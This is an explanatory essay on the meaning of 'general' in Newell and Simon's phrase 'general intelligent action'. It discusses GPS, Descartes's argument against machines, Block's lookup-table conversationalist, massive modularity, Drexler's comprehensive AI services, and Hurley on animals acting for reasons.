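# What "general" means in general intelligent action

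## What Newell and Simon meant by "general intelligent action"

The phrase "general intelligent action" comes from the 1975 Turing Award lecture by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976). They meant "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". A system has that scope if, in any real situation, it can behave in a way that serves its own ends and meets the demands of its environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity".

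People have disagreed ever since about what the word "general" adds. It might describe the types of action a system can take, the situations it can cope with, the goals it can pursue, the fields it can work in or the things it can learn. In practice, a system can be general in some of these ways but not others. For example, it may be able to make an open-ended range of decisions across many fields but have only a few types of action for carrying them out. It is not obvious whether such a system is general or narrow.

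### Agents, goals and domains

A thermostat, a chess program and a person are all agents in a loose sense, because each receives information about its surroundings and selects actions. An agent's environment is everything it acts on and receives information from, together with the rules for how these things change. The thermostat's environment is a room, a heater and the weather outside. The chess program's is a board and an opponent, and the person's is more or less the world.

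The word "action" can mean either a primitive action or an action type. A primitive action is the smallest output a system can produce, such as switching a heater on, making one chess move or contracting a muscle. An action type is a class of actions grouped by what they do, such as moving a piece, sending a message or lifting a box. A person can perform a great many action types with the same few hundred muscles, whereas a thermostat's two primitive actions only turn heat on or off.

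A policy is the rule that determines an agent's next action from what it has observed and from its goal, if it has been given one. The thermostat's policy can be written in one line, "turn the heat on below 19 degrees and off above 21." A chess program's policy may involve searching through thousands of continuations, and nobody can write down a person's. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent acts to bring about, and a task is a goal together with the circumstances in which the agent has to reach it, such as forcing checkmate from a particular position. A domain is a field of problems that share objects and rules, such as Go, chemistry or human conversation. Chess is one domain that contains an enormous number of tasks. A narrow system is competent in one domain or a few and cannot extend itself to others. The thermostat and the chess program are both narrow, though the chess program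 is far more capable.

### The definition, clause by clause

"Any real situation" is the most demanding part of the definition. The word "any" rules out the chess program, because a chess position is the only kind of situation it can register. The word "real" limits the requirement to situations that arise in the world, rather than every environment a mathematician could write down. Newell and Simon also wrote that suitable behaviour "can occur", which describes a capacity and doesn't guarantee a particular result, since a sailor whose boat capsizes may do everything right and still drown.

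The ends in the definition are those "of the system". Earlier in the same lecture, however, Newell and Simon measured intelligence by the ability to achieve "stated ends", which sounds more like goals that somebody else sets. Read literally, the definition would include a machine that ably pursued a single built-in goal in any environment, even if nobody could ever give it another goal. The comparison with human action suggests that such a machine would not qualify, since people take up new goals all the time. Newell and Simon did not settle the question.

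Meeting "the demands of the environment" means acting differently when circumstances differ, while keeping the same goal. A thermostat does this only in response to temperature. If someone leaves a window open in January, it will run the heater all night, while a person with the same goal would get up and shut the window. Newell and Simon did not specify how an agent should acquire its adaptability, and they did not mention learning in their definition. An agent that started with every response already in place would meet the definition, if such an agent were possible.

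The rest of the lecture makes clear why the last clause mentions speed and complexity. Real systems have limited processing resources, and Newell and Simon set aside imaginary machines that could search every branch of an exponentially growing tree in parallel. In chess, their example, checkmate is a simple test for a won game, but neither people nor machines had a method for generating a winning strategy directly. Players have to try out moves and judge them by approximate, often mistaken measures, so imperfect chess does not count against a person's generality. For a system with limited resources, intelligence consists in "making wise choices of what to do next".

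This clause is also the most elastic. If the limits are tight enough, almost anything qualifies: a thermostat behaves appropriately in every situation that is simple enough for a thermostat. Only the comparison with people prevents this, so the human standard carries more of the weight than the formula that follows it. And the human standard is itself loose. It concerns scope, so a system could match it while doing many things worse than an expert. But no single adult can fly an airliner, remove an appendix and interpret from Tamil, and Newell and Simon did not specify whether they had in mind one person, one person given time to learn, or humanity as a whole. (Some later critics deny that human action is general at all.)

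The definition doesn't list required actions, so a machine can satisfy it without being able to walk, talk or lift boxes. But the system does need some suitable response in every real situation. On this reading, a missing type of action counts against generality only where it leaves the system with nothing appropriate to do. For example, a person who cannot lift a piano can hire movers, but a chess program that receives news of a fire has no move that helps.

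Newell's later work supports this reading. In his 1980 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published as the report *The Knowledge Level* (1981), Newell proposed describing an agent purely by its goals, its knowledge and its body, leaving out how it works inside. One law then predicts its behaviour: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell admitted that the law often fails to single out one action, for example when two goals conflict. He allowed the body to be any physical system with any means of affecting its environment, and spoke of it as a set of actions only for simplicity. The body limits what the agent can achieve, but its complexity lies outside the agent as Newell described it.

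In *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) listed ten requirements that might shape the fixed structure of the human mind. The first four cover much the same ground as the 1976 definition: flexible behaviour, pursuit of goals, operation in real time, and a rich and detailed environment. Under the fourth they included control of a motor system with many degrees of freedom, which is the closest thing in these texts to a requirement for varied physical action. But they were describing what a theory of human beings has to explain, and the fact that human beings have complicated bodies does not mean that every general agent needs a complicated body.

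### Programs for foreseeable tasks

Newell and Simon used the phrase in response to most artificial intelligence research up to 1976, in which researchers picked a domain that seemed to call for intelligence and then wrote a program for it. They counted scores of such programs, if not hundreds, for puzzles, games, scheduling and similar tasks. The early chess programs were considered successes if they played legally and with some sign of purpose, and within ten or fifteen years their successors were competing with serious amateurs.

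Newell and Simon observed that when a task is limited enough in scope, a designer can accurately foresee all the variations in the environment, which hides how much intelligence the work of computers requires. Chess fits this description imperfectly. Nobody can foresee every position, but the programmer knows in advance that every position will consist of pieces on 64 squares and that only certain moves will be legal. Newell and Simon contrasted such work with machines that could act as people's agents and handle "the full contingencies of the natural world" unaided. Descartes had drawn a related contrast in 1637, between reason and special-purpose organs. On this account, the complaint against the chess program concerns how much its designer could anticipate, which is a separate matter from how few things the program can do.

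### The symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon defined general intelligent action in order to state a hypothesis about what produces it. A physical symbol system is a machine that arranges symbols, which are physical patterns, into larger structures and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those structures. A structure designates an object if the system can use the structure to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. Some structures designate processes, which the system can then carry out, much as a computer runs a stored program. According to the physical symbol system hypothesis, a system of this kind has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. "Necessary" means that any system that shows general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any such system, if large enough,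 can be organised further to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical claim that could be false.

Sufficiency here means that a physical symbol system has the potential for general intelligent action. Anderson and Perlis (2002), in *Symbol Systems*, note that Newell later showed physical symbol systems to be equivalent to universal machines, which can carry out any computation given the right program. An ordinary laptop is in practice such a machine, but with nothing installed it does nothing intelligent. Being able to run any program is different from being able to act well in any situation, and the hypothesis is a conjecture that a machine with the first ability can be given the second.

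One can accept Newell and Simon's definition of general intelligent action and still reject their hypothesis that it requires symbols. Researchers in embodied cognition hold that much of intelligence depends on close physical interaction with the surroundings, without symbols. Anderson and Perlis describe Genghis, Rodney Brooks's six-legged robot, which walks using simple controllers that raise, lower and swing its legs in response to one another. Simon and his colleague Alonso Vera replied in 1993 that critics had interpreted "symbol" too narrowly. Anderson and Perlis find this defence convincing for some of the disputed systems but strained for Genghis. Genghis only walks, so it cannot refute a claim about general intelligence. The more serious objection is that human thought may rest on many capacities like Genghis's walking. Even if it does, the meaning of "general intelligent action"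 wouldn't change, because the phrase is defined by the scope of human action.

### The General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon had been trying to build something general for almost twenty years by then. They first developed the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957 with J. C. Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes its overall organisation, and Newell's manual for a later version, *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (1963), gives the fullest account of the code. Newell explained there that the name reflected an "aspiration" to handle a wide range of tasks, and also the fact that much of the program did not depend on any particular task.

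GPS worked by reducing the differences between its present state and a goal. *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a short teaching page from the University of Texas at Austin, lists the components: a set of states, operators that change one state into another, a procedure for finding the differences between two states, and a table connecting each difference with operators that might reduce it. The program found a difference, looked up a relevant operator and tried to apply it. If the operator did not fit the present state, GPS created the subgoal of reaching a state that the operator did fit and worked on it in the same way, so the goals formed a branching tree.

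One problem in Newell's manual was to turn the logical expression "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". The two halves are in the opposite order, and the first expression has an "if" where the second has an "or". One solution swaps the halves, rewrites "if not P then Q" as "P or Q", and then swaps P and Q.

The core of GPS dealt only with objects, operators and differences in the abstract. It contained nothing about logic, and the same core could work on missionaries and cannibals, a puzzle about ferrying two groups of people across a river without letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries. GPS was general in that sense, and few other programs of its day were.

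But GPS's general method worked only on problems that people had already put into the right form. It could not start on a new domain until somebody had written what Newell termed a task environment part, containing the operators, the tests for differences and the table connecting them. The core took about 4,700 words of memory. The part for logic needed another 2,100 and the part for the river puzzle 900, and these were the only two complete parts in the 1963 version. GPS also worked in one task environment at a time. When it switched to another, it erased the routines and data of the old one, so it could not use facts from logic in the river puzzle.

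Putting a problem into the right form can be most of the work of solving it. Newell's 1980 address included a well-known example, in which one has to show that dominoes covering two squares each cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Searching through all the arrangements is hopeless, but counting colours settles the matter quickly, since each domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners have the same colour. Newell reported that nobody had found a reasonable way to pose the search for a good representation as a problem that a program could tackle. Four years earlier, he and Simon had likewise placed the question of how a system constructs its own problem space at the frontier of research. GPS therefore fell well short of their own definition, because it had to be given operators and a table of differences, which real situations do not supply.

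Newell spent much of his later career on such limits. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) describes his effort to find and overcome the inflexibilities that kept these early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind. That effort led to Soar, a program architecture descended from GPS. In *Soar* (1986), Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom set three aims for it: to work on the full range of tasks, from routine to open-ended, to use the full range of methods those tasks require, and to learn about every aspect of those tasks. The 1976 definition had left out learning. Laird and colleagues acknowledged that, among other limitations, Soar still could not acquire new tasks automatically or interact with an external task environment. They considered the lack of interaction unfinished work and continued to describe Soar as an architecture for general intelligence.

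The texts by Newell, Simon and their colleagues thus give different degrees of support to the five things that "general" might describe.

| "General" applied to | What it would mean | Position in these texts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The system has many types of action | Absent from the 1976 definition; in 1981 Newell allowed any kind of body |
| Situations | It can act suitably in whatever real circumstances arise | Explicit in the definition |
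| Goals | It can pursue many different ends, including new ones | Left open by the words "ends of the system" |
| Domains | It can work in many fields, or combine them | Implied by the human standard; GPS took one domain at a time |
| Learning | It can become competent at tasks that are new to it | Absent in 1976; an explicit aim for Laird and colleagues in 1986 |

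## General action from a collection of special-purpose devices

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes argued that no machine could act as flexibly as a person. He imagined a machine that looked human and imitated human actions as closely as possible, and he proposed two tests for telling it from a real person. The machine might utter words, and might even cry out when someone touched it in a certain place, but it could not arrange words into a sensible answer to whatever people said to it. And although it might do some things as well as people do, or better, it would fail at others. His reasons for expecting these failures amount to three premises and a conclusion:

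1. Reason is a "universal instrument", which people can use in all kinds of situations.
2. A machine has only organs, meaning working parts, and these need a particular arrangement for each particular action.
3. No machine could have enough organs to act in all the occurrences of life as reason enables people to act.
4. Any machine will therefore fail somewhere, and its failures will reveal that it does not act from understanding.

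Wheeler (2008), in *God's Machines*, treats the language test as one case of the wider test, because Descartes explained the machine's failures without mentioning language. On this reading, the argument is about an open-ended range of situations, and conversation is one activity that involves such a range.

Descartes did not think that extra types of action would help. He pointed out that magpies and parrots can utter words but cannot speak in a way that shows they understand what they are saying, while people born deaf and unable to speak invent signs and converse with anyone who has the leisure to learn them. On this account, a parrot has a type of action that some people lack but is still far less general than they are. (Some philosophers now credit animals with reasons that are tied to particular contexts.) Descartes also did not take excellence at a single task as a sign of a mind, since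 a clock measures time more accurately than people can.

### A practical impossibility

Descartes wrote that it was *moralement impossible* for a machine to have enough organs, which the standard English translation gives as "for all practical purposes impossible". Wheeler accepts this translation because Descartes explained elsewhere that people are morally certain of things they never normally doubt in the conduct of life, even though those things could, absolutely speaking, be false. A machine with enough organs is therefore conceivable, and Descartes was making what Wheeler calls a "scientifically informed empirical bet" that no one could build one in practice.

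The bet reflected the machines that Descartes knew. In the weakest sense, a machine is any material system that runs on blind physical causes. In a stronger sense, it can also work correctly or incorrectly. A broken clock, for example, obeys the laws of physics just as a working one does, but it fails to tell the time. Every machine of this second kind in Descartes's world was also a special-purpose device or a set of such devices working together. But a machine need not be built this way by definition, and Wheeler finds that Descartes left room for an exception.

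Descartes thought the organs could do more than produce fixed responses to stimuli. He believed that fluids flowing through the nerves could alter the structure of the brain, so that a body's later responses would depend on its earlier experience. He also thought that a hungry body could start looking for food without the mind, although in people reason might then stop it. Wheeler calls a device special-purpose if it produces suitable actions only within some restricted range of tasks, so a special-purpose device can still learn and remember.

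### Counting the organs

Suppose an agent can detect 30 features of its surroundings, such as smoke, darkness or a person speaking, each of which is either present or absent. The features can combine in 2<sup>30</sup> ways, which makes about 1.07 billion situations. A machine with a separate arrangement for each situation would need that many arrangements, and every further feature would double the number. Storage is no longer a serious obstacle at this size, since a table with one yes-or-no response for each situation would take up 134 megabytes, but filling in the table at one entry per second without stopping would take 34 years. With 300 features there would be about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> situations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10<sup>80</sup>).

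Rules that combine features avoid most of this work. "Leave if there is smoke and nobody is cooking" depends on only two features, so it covers a quarter of the situations, about 268 million. Another kind of rule gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present, and acts if the total passes a threshold. This rule needs just 31 numbers and gives an answer in all 1.07 billion situations.

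The answer also has to be right, and a compact rule can be right only if the correct responses follow a pattern. Most of the possible ways of filling in the table follow no pattern and could not be described much more briefly than by copying out the table. But if the correct responses in everyday life had no pattern, reason could not find them either. People do cope with situations they have never met before, so the patterns must exist, and a machine might exploit them too. We therefore cannot infer how many organs a machine would need from the number of situations alone. It depends on how many situations one organ can handle, and Descartes gave no way of working that out.

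### The computer as a reply

The digital computer undermines the premise that a machine needs a particular organ, arranged in a particular way, for each action. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory, so loading different instructions gives it a different job without rewiring. Each job still needs its own arrangement, in the form of a program, but one device can run any number of programs in turn, and a program can be a compact rule. Wheeler treats general-purpose reasoning machines as a type that Descartes had no opportunity to consider, and gives Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver as an example.

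Wheeler nevertheless thinks that this reply fails because of the frame problem, which is the problem of how a system finds, among everything it has stored, the few things that matter now. He illustrates it with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot needs to fetch its power source from a room that also contains a bomb. It pulls out the wagon that holds the power source, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that checks every side effect of every plan before acting. This robot never moves, because there are far too many side effects to check, and nearly all of them, such as the change in the number of objects in the room, are irrelevant.

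If the designers add rules of thumb for what is relevant, the robot needs further rules to work out which of those are relevant at the moment, and so on. According to critics whom Wheeler cites, most AI researchers had avoided this problem by working in restricted worlds, where the programmer could define every possible context in advance. Newell and Simon had made much the same complaint about programs for foreseeable tasks.

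A special-purpose device can escape the frame problem entirely. Wheeler's example is Barbara Webb's robot model of a female cricket, which finds a mate by following his song. The cricket's eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer to the sound, and she turns towards that side. Two nerve cells link her ears to her movements, and their timing matches the rhythm of her own species' song. Other sounds fail to steer her, so she never has to decide what to ignore. However, she can do nothing else with this equipment, and Wheeler sees no reason to think that adding more devices of the same kind would produce human flexibility. This leaves him with a dilemma, because general-purpose reasoning runs into the frame problem and special-purpose devices seem unable to match what people do.

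Wheeler tentatively proposed meeting Descartes's challenge with a kind of artificial neural network in which simulated gases spread and change how the units behave, so that a single network can reorganise itself as it runs. Researchers had evolved such networks to steer robots in simple tasks. But Wheeler knew of no proof that these networks could switch between contexts, and concluded in 2008 that the challenge remained "essentially unanswered".

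That conclusion is now out of date, at least for conversation. Kriuk (2026) observes in the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that one large pretrained model can write poetry, summarise law, explain thermodynamics and debug computer code, often as well as a competent human generalist. Descartes's first test was to answer whatever people say, which he thought even the dullest person could do and no machine could. These models usually pick out what matters in a conversation without checking each stored fact for relevance. His other test covers all the occurrences of life and is much harder to pass through conversation alone.

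Kriuk argues that scaling up such models produces only "broader narrow intelligence", mainly because their structure is fixed. If a decision tree (a branching series of simple questions) would suit a problem better than a neural network, the network does not turn into one. But a fixed structure makes a device narrow only if it also fixes the tasks the device can be given. A stored-program computer, such as a laptop, can run new programs without having its processor rewired. Kriuk's stronger objection is that the models still depend on people to choose the training data, the objectives and hundreds of other settings. A system whose breadth comes from such choices may be unable to extend itself when nobody is there to make new ones.

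### Breadth from a list

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that converses entirely from memory. The number of strings of sentences that somebody could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Programmers record every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with it, chooses one at random and prints that string's second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, the machine finds a string that begins with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

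This machine would reply sensibly on any subject, yet Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply and the intelligence is therefore theirs. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block also extended the example beyond typed conversation. He argued that an intelligent being's senses could register only a finite number of stimuli in a finite time, so programmers could in principle list those too and build a robot that acted in every possible situation just as intelligently as a person.

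Such a robot would meet Newell and Simon's definition of general intelligent action, and its behaviour would be as broad as a person's. But nothing in the list is general, because no entry helps the machine with any other entry. If the programmers left out one remark, the machine would have no reply to it, even if its memory held a million conversations that differed from the current one by a single word.

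Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agreed that the machine lacks intelligence but denied that its internal processes are the reason. He attributed the lack to the nature of its linguistic behaviour, and compared the machine to a suitor reciting romantic poetry that somebody else is whispering to him. On either view, judging intelligence from a transcript requires knowing where the replies came from as well as whether they are sensible.

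Block needed his machine to be only logically possible, because he was attacking a theory about the concept of intelligence. Descartes was making a claim about what is possible in practice, and the size of Block's machine supports that claim. Block assumed roughly 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and about 100 such sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> strings. Storing the conversations as a branching tree, with a single reply to each remark, would avoid much repetition. But if the interrogator types half of the sentences, about 10<sup>750</sup> branches remain, still far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

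So a real machine that can talk sensibly for an hour about anything is not working from a list like this. It must have a more compact method that uses what different conversations have in common. Newell and Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, and one could amend the behavioural definition to require this. Block replied that anyone who does so has already conceded that internal processes matter. He added that human thought may only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful, in which case a strict requirement would exclude people.

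Broad behaviour is therefore good evidence of a general method, but the evidence is weaker in short or undemanding tests. Block suggested that a machine with a modest number of stored trees and some conversational tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored in a long conversation, misread questions and ramble. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and answering with stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

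### The mind as a collection

Descartes assumed that people have a universal instrument, and some psychologists think he was wrong. If human action comes from a collection of special-purpose devices, then such a collection can produce general intelligent action, because Newell and Simon defined the term by reference to human action.

The modern debate began with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) describes Fodor's modules as reflex-like devices that process narrow types of information in stereotyped ways. Fodor suggested nine typical features, including speed, automatic operation and encapsulation. Outside information cannot influence the processing in an encapsulated system, which is why a visual illusion persists after the viewer learns it is an illusion. Fodor thought that peripheral systems, such as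 vision, were modular and that central ones, such as reasoning, were not.

Leda Cosmides, John Tooby, Dan Sperber and others proposed that many or most central systems are modular too, a view known as massive modularity. Cosmides, for example, explained some experimental results on reasoning by proposing a module for detecting cheats. Barrett and Kurzban, who defend massive modularity, give three reasons to expect it. Specialised mechanisms are likely to work better than a few general ones. They also avoid the explosion of possible inferences, because each has built-in information about its own problem, as the cricket does. And organisms face such varied problems that they need different mental organs, just as they need both a heart and a liver.

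In their view, much of the criticism is based on a misunderstanding of the word "module". Critics show that some mental process is slow, or open to outside information, and conclude that it is not a module. That conclusion follows only if "module" is defined in something like Fodor's sense. Cosmides, Tooby and Sperber use the word to mean a functionally specialised mechanism, which could have access to information from all over the mind, provided that it processes only certain kinds.

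This defence makes massive modularity more plausible but less of a threat to Descartes. Barrett and Kurzban would count even a working memory buffer, which holds information for brief use, as modular in their sense. Its job is specialised but is part of conversation, chess and cooking. If a module can serve such different activities, there could also be a module for reasoning about any subject, which would be hard to distinguish from a universal instrument. Massive modularity therefore conflicts with Descartes only if each device has a restricted range of subjects as well as a specialised job.

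Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, examine what they regard as the strongest argument for that stricter view. An evolved mind had to solve all the problems our ancestors faced, and it also had to outperform every competing design. Drawing on the AI of the time, they judged that general-purpose mechanisms with the right specialised information might meet the first requirement but would not meet the second. Since then, one general training procedure has produced models as broad as those Kriuk describes, which shows that a general-purpose learner can be very capable. However, these models learn from far more text than any person could read, whereas evolution was limited by what one animal could learn and eat. It therefore remains open whether evolution would have produced such a learner.

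### What counts as one domain

The dispute is hard to settle partly because psychologists seldom define what a domain is. Wheeler and Atkinson find at least five things a domain might be: the information that goes into a mental process, the mechanism that processes it, the information that comes out, the resulting behaviour, and the problem the organism has to solve.

They define a domain by the problem, as either an adaptive problem (one that affected our ancestors' reproductive success) or a set of suitably related ones. A mechanism is more or less general depending on how many such problems it can help to solve. In their comparison, a desktop computer is more general than a pocket calculator, which is more general than an abacus. They also distinguish a mechanism from the information it uses, so a general mechanism can work with specialised information. The General Problem Solver did this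 when it applied the same core to logic and to a river-crossing puzzle.

But it is unclear which problems are "suitably related". In one example, Wheeler and Atkinson treat throwing to injure or kill "one's dinner or enemy" as a single problem, although hunting and fighting could as easily be two. A mechanism that evolved under both pressures would be specialised if they are one problem and slightly general if they are two. Wheeler and Atkinson conclude that in many evolutionary scenarios it may be impossible to draw a firm line between specialised and general features.

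Barrett and Kurzban instead define domains by the formal properties of a mechanism's inputs, because they think a brain system has no other way to select what it processes. A mechanism that evolved for one purpose can then respond to anything of the right form. This definition may suit brains, but it gives odd results for other systems. A language model that accepts only text would have a single domain, even though the text might be about chemistry, marriage or Go. Under Wheeler and Atkinson's definition, Go is not a domain, because no ancestor's survival depended on it.

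Domains in the ordinary sense also have unclear boundaries. Card games might be one domain or several hundred, so "competent in five domains" means little until someone specifies how large a domain is. Some comparisons hold wherever the boundaries are drawn. If one system can do everything another can do and more, it is the broader of the two. Two systems with different strengths cannot be ranked so simply.

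### Services that build services

Descartes's machine and Block's both have a stock of devices or responses that somebody completed in advance. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a collection of AI services that can add to itself. Each service performs tasks for a person or another program. Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One of Drexler's examples is a translation service, which might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry to work well but would still only translate text.

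Drexler's central claim is that a collection of such services is general if it includes the service of developing new services, even if no single service in it is general. He called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In a 2018 talk (transcript in Effective Altruism, 2018), he said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI" (artificial general intelligence). By this standard, ten services might be enough if one of them could build whatever was missing, whereas a fixed collection of ten thousand would be broad but not general.

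Drexler described the arrangement as a space of tasks with services as tiles. Each tile covers the tasks that one service can perform, so broader services have larger tiles. A gap between tiles is a task that no service can yet perform. A second layer of tiles, behind the first, contains systems that can learn to fill a gap on demand, and a third layer behind that contains systems that do AI research and development. The tiles in these deeper layers are very large but slow and expensive to use for the first time.

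The time it takes to build a new service matters in any test of general action. A person or machine can take a week to build the right service for a new chemistry problem, but a fire requires an immediate response. Newell and Simon's definition allows for limits of speed, and a collection that builds its responses only when it needs them will reach those limits sooner than one that has them ready.

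Drexler's proposal may also seem to rely on a universal instrument, since a service that can build a service for any task looks very much like one. Drexler answers that building a service is itself a collection of narrower jobs, such as choosing a design, selecting a training method and testing the result. Software could already do some of this in 2019, but people still had to define the range of designs it searched. His answer works if a limited set of such jobs, in different combinations, is enough to build a service for any new task. Whether it is enough is an empirical question, much like the one Descartes's argument depended on.

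### Joining the parts

A collection of services also needs something to decide which one to use. Wheeler had raised this difficulty about minds, saying that no one had explained how the right special-purpose mechanism takes control at the right moment. If a general-purpose reasoner makes the choice, the collection again depends on a universal instrument and again faces the frame problem.

Drexler thought that a simple kind of matching could handle much of the task of choosing services. A neural network can represent tasks and services as points in a space with many dimensions, placing each service close to the tasks that suit it. The system then looks for the services nearest to a new task. This search takes little computation even on a large scale, and he cited a method that could find 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million points in milliseconds. He also described a translation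 system from 2017 in which one component sent fragments of sentences to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands. The small networks came to deal with different aspects of the text during training, without anyone assigning them specialities.

This kind of matching starts from an already specified task, but in everyday life people often have to notice that there is a task. A woman who smells smoke while filling in a tax form should stop, even though nobody has asked her to deal with a fire. Wheeler similarly distinguishes moving to the next phase of a task from reconsidering what the task is, and he counts only the second as switching contexts.

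Plans that draw on several fields raise a further difficulty. Drexler pointed out that running a chemical plant involves chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and that coordinating them takes little of the expertise that each requires. That is probably true on most days, but not if the price of a solvent doubles and a different reaction would give the same product without it. The finance service has the price and the chemistry service could find the reaction, but the plant will keep buying the solvent unless something connects the two.

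Drexler denied that well-integrated general intelligence requires a single agent. Some of his services coordinate others, and a coordinator could finish its work and stop, with no lasting goals of its own. Companies already combine the knowledge of many specialists, though they employ managers to help. I think the objection does establish the weaker claim that a general collection needs parts that can relate one domain to another, and that separate experts are not enough.

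### Wholes and parts

A system can differ in generality from its parts. A laptop that holds only a chess program is narrow, although its processor is general-purpose. Drexler's collection of services might be general even though each service is narrow, just as a company can design, build and sell an aircraft that no employee could produce alone.

If generality belongs to the whole, we need to know what the whole includes. Block contrasted his machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only while someone is at the other end. His machine would keep replying after its programmers had gone home, until it ran out of recorded conversations. In Drexler's proposal, people may still choose the goals and notice when something has gone wrong. The generality then belongs to the people and the services together, and the services might achieve little new without the people. A 2026 dispute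 over crediting one AI model with another's results raises the same question of boundaries.

However, outside help does not always count against a system. Someone who hires movers for a piano has still noticed the problem and chosen a way to solve it. A collection of services could get similar credit for using outside help if those two steps also happened within the collection.

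## What it means to be limited to certain types of action

A woman who phones a removal firm to get her piano upstairs has pressed some keys and spoken a few sentences, but in another sense she has moved a piano. Both descriptions are accurate, so counting the types of action she can take requires first choosing how to describe them.

### Counting actions

Counts for machines vary just as much. A Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can only read a symbol on a tape, write a symbol, move one square left or right and change its internal state. A chess program has one type of action if we treat every move as the same type, 1,792 if we count the pairs of squares that some piece can move between, and about 3,800 for each side if we also distinguish the pieces. On the larger counts, the chess program has far more types of action than the Turing machine. But a Turing machine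 with the right program can carry out any computation, including everything the chess program does.

The Turing machine makes up for its few operations by combining them. A machine with four keys can produce 4<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, different sequences in 20 presses. A machine with a hundred keys can produce a trillion in six. Having fewer keys therefore makes the sequences longer without necessarily ruling out any result. Four presses on the four-key machine give 256 combinations, enough to represent every key on the typist's keyboard. With a suitable code, the machine could write any letter the typist could, using four times as many presses.

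The effect of the sequences depends on what the keys control. If the keys move a counter up, down, left or right on a large board, the 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 presses lead to only 441 different squares, because the order of the moves doesn't affect where the counter ends up. If each key sends a lift to one of four floors, every sequence ends with the lift on one of those four.

An agent's reach, as used here, is the set of results that some sequence of its primitive actions could bring about in its environment in the time available. Reach does not depend on how actions are counted. Writing a letter might count as one action or as two thousand key presses, but the same letters are possible either way. Reach is also a real limit. Like the chess program, AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, could do nothing in response to a fire.

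It can be hard to tell from a system's equipment which actions it can perform. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot tasks recalls thinking that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras, after training on more demonstrations.

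### Reasons that guide an action

An agent can be limited in which reasons can guide its actions, as well as in which actions it can perform. A cat walking across a keyboard could in principle press any sequence of keys that a novelist could, but nothing about the plot of a novel affects which key the cat presses next.

The philosopher Susan Hurley examined limits of this kind in animals, first in *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003) and then in a longer chapter, *Making sense of animals* (2006). She began with classical conditioning. If food normally arrives in a certain place, an animal will come to salivate there or approach the place. To test whether the animal approaches in order to get the food, an experimenter can use an omission schedule, in which approaching cancels the food. The animal keeps approaching anyway, which shows that the approach is not a means to an end, even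 though it is normally useful.

Pressing a lever for food is different. Rats press less when pressing no longer produces food. But they are oddly slow to respond when the food itself becomes unpleasant, as when experimenters pair sugar with nausea. The two responses that Hurley compares have opposite weaknesses:

| What changes | Approaching the food place | Pressing the lever |
|---|---|---|
| The response no longer helps the rat get food | Continues | Declines |
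| The food becomes unpleasant | Declines at once | Declines only after the rat has had the food again |

Hurley took from the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson the requirement that an intentional action respond to both kinds of change. The agent must want the result and have information about whether the action leads to it, and this desire and information must combine sensibly to produce the action. The agent can then try another means to the same end, or use a familiar means for a new end. An animal with ten fixed responses can do ten things, but one that can use any of ten means for any of ten ends has a hundred possible pairings.

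A thermostat also adjusts to circumstances, but Hurley did not think it acts for reasons. An agent that acts for reasons can make mistakes, and nothing in a thermostat distinguishes pursuing one temperature badly from pursuing a different one well. She suggested that more complex control, combined with a function from evolutionary history, could make mistakes possible, though she admitted she had no conclusive argument for this.

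An agent that combines ends and means flexibly may still do so in only one context. Suppose a monkey sees that A dominates B and that B dominates C, infers that A dominates C, and uses this in pursuing various goals. She may still be unable to infer that tree A has more fruit than tree C when tree A has more than tree B and tree B has more than tree C. The two inferences have the same form, but she might have evolved to make only the social one. Hurley called such abilities "islands of practical rationality".

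An agent with what Hurley called full conceptual abilities can reuse the parts of a thought in any context. It can recognise that dominance and quantities of fruit share a structure, so it can apply a pattern of reasoning from one domain in all the others. Descartes's "universal instrument" would need this sort of freedom from context.

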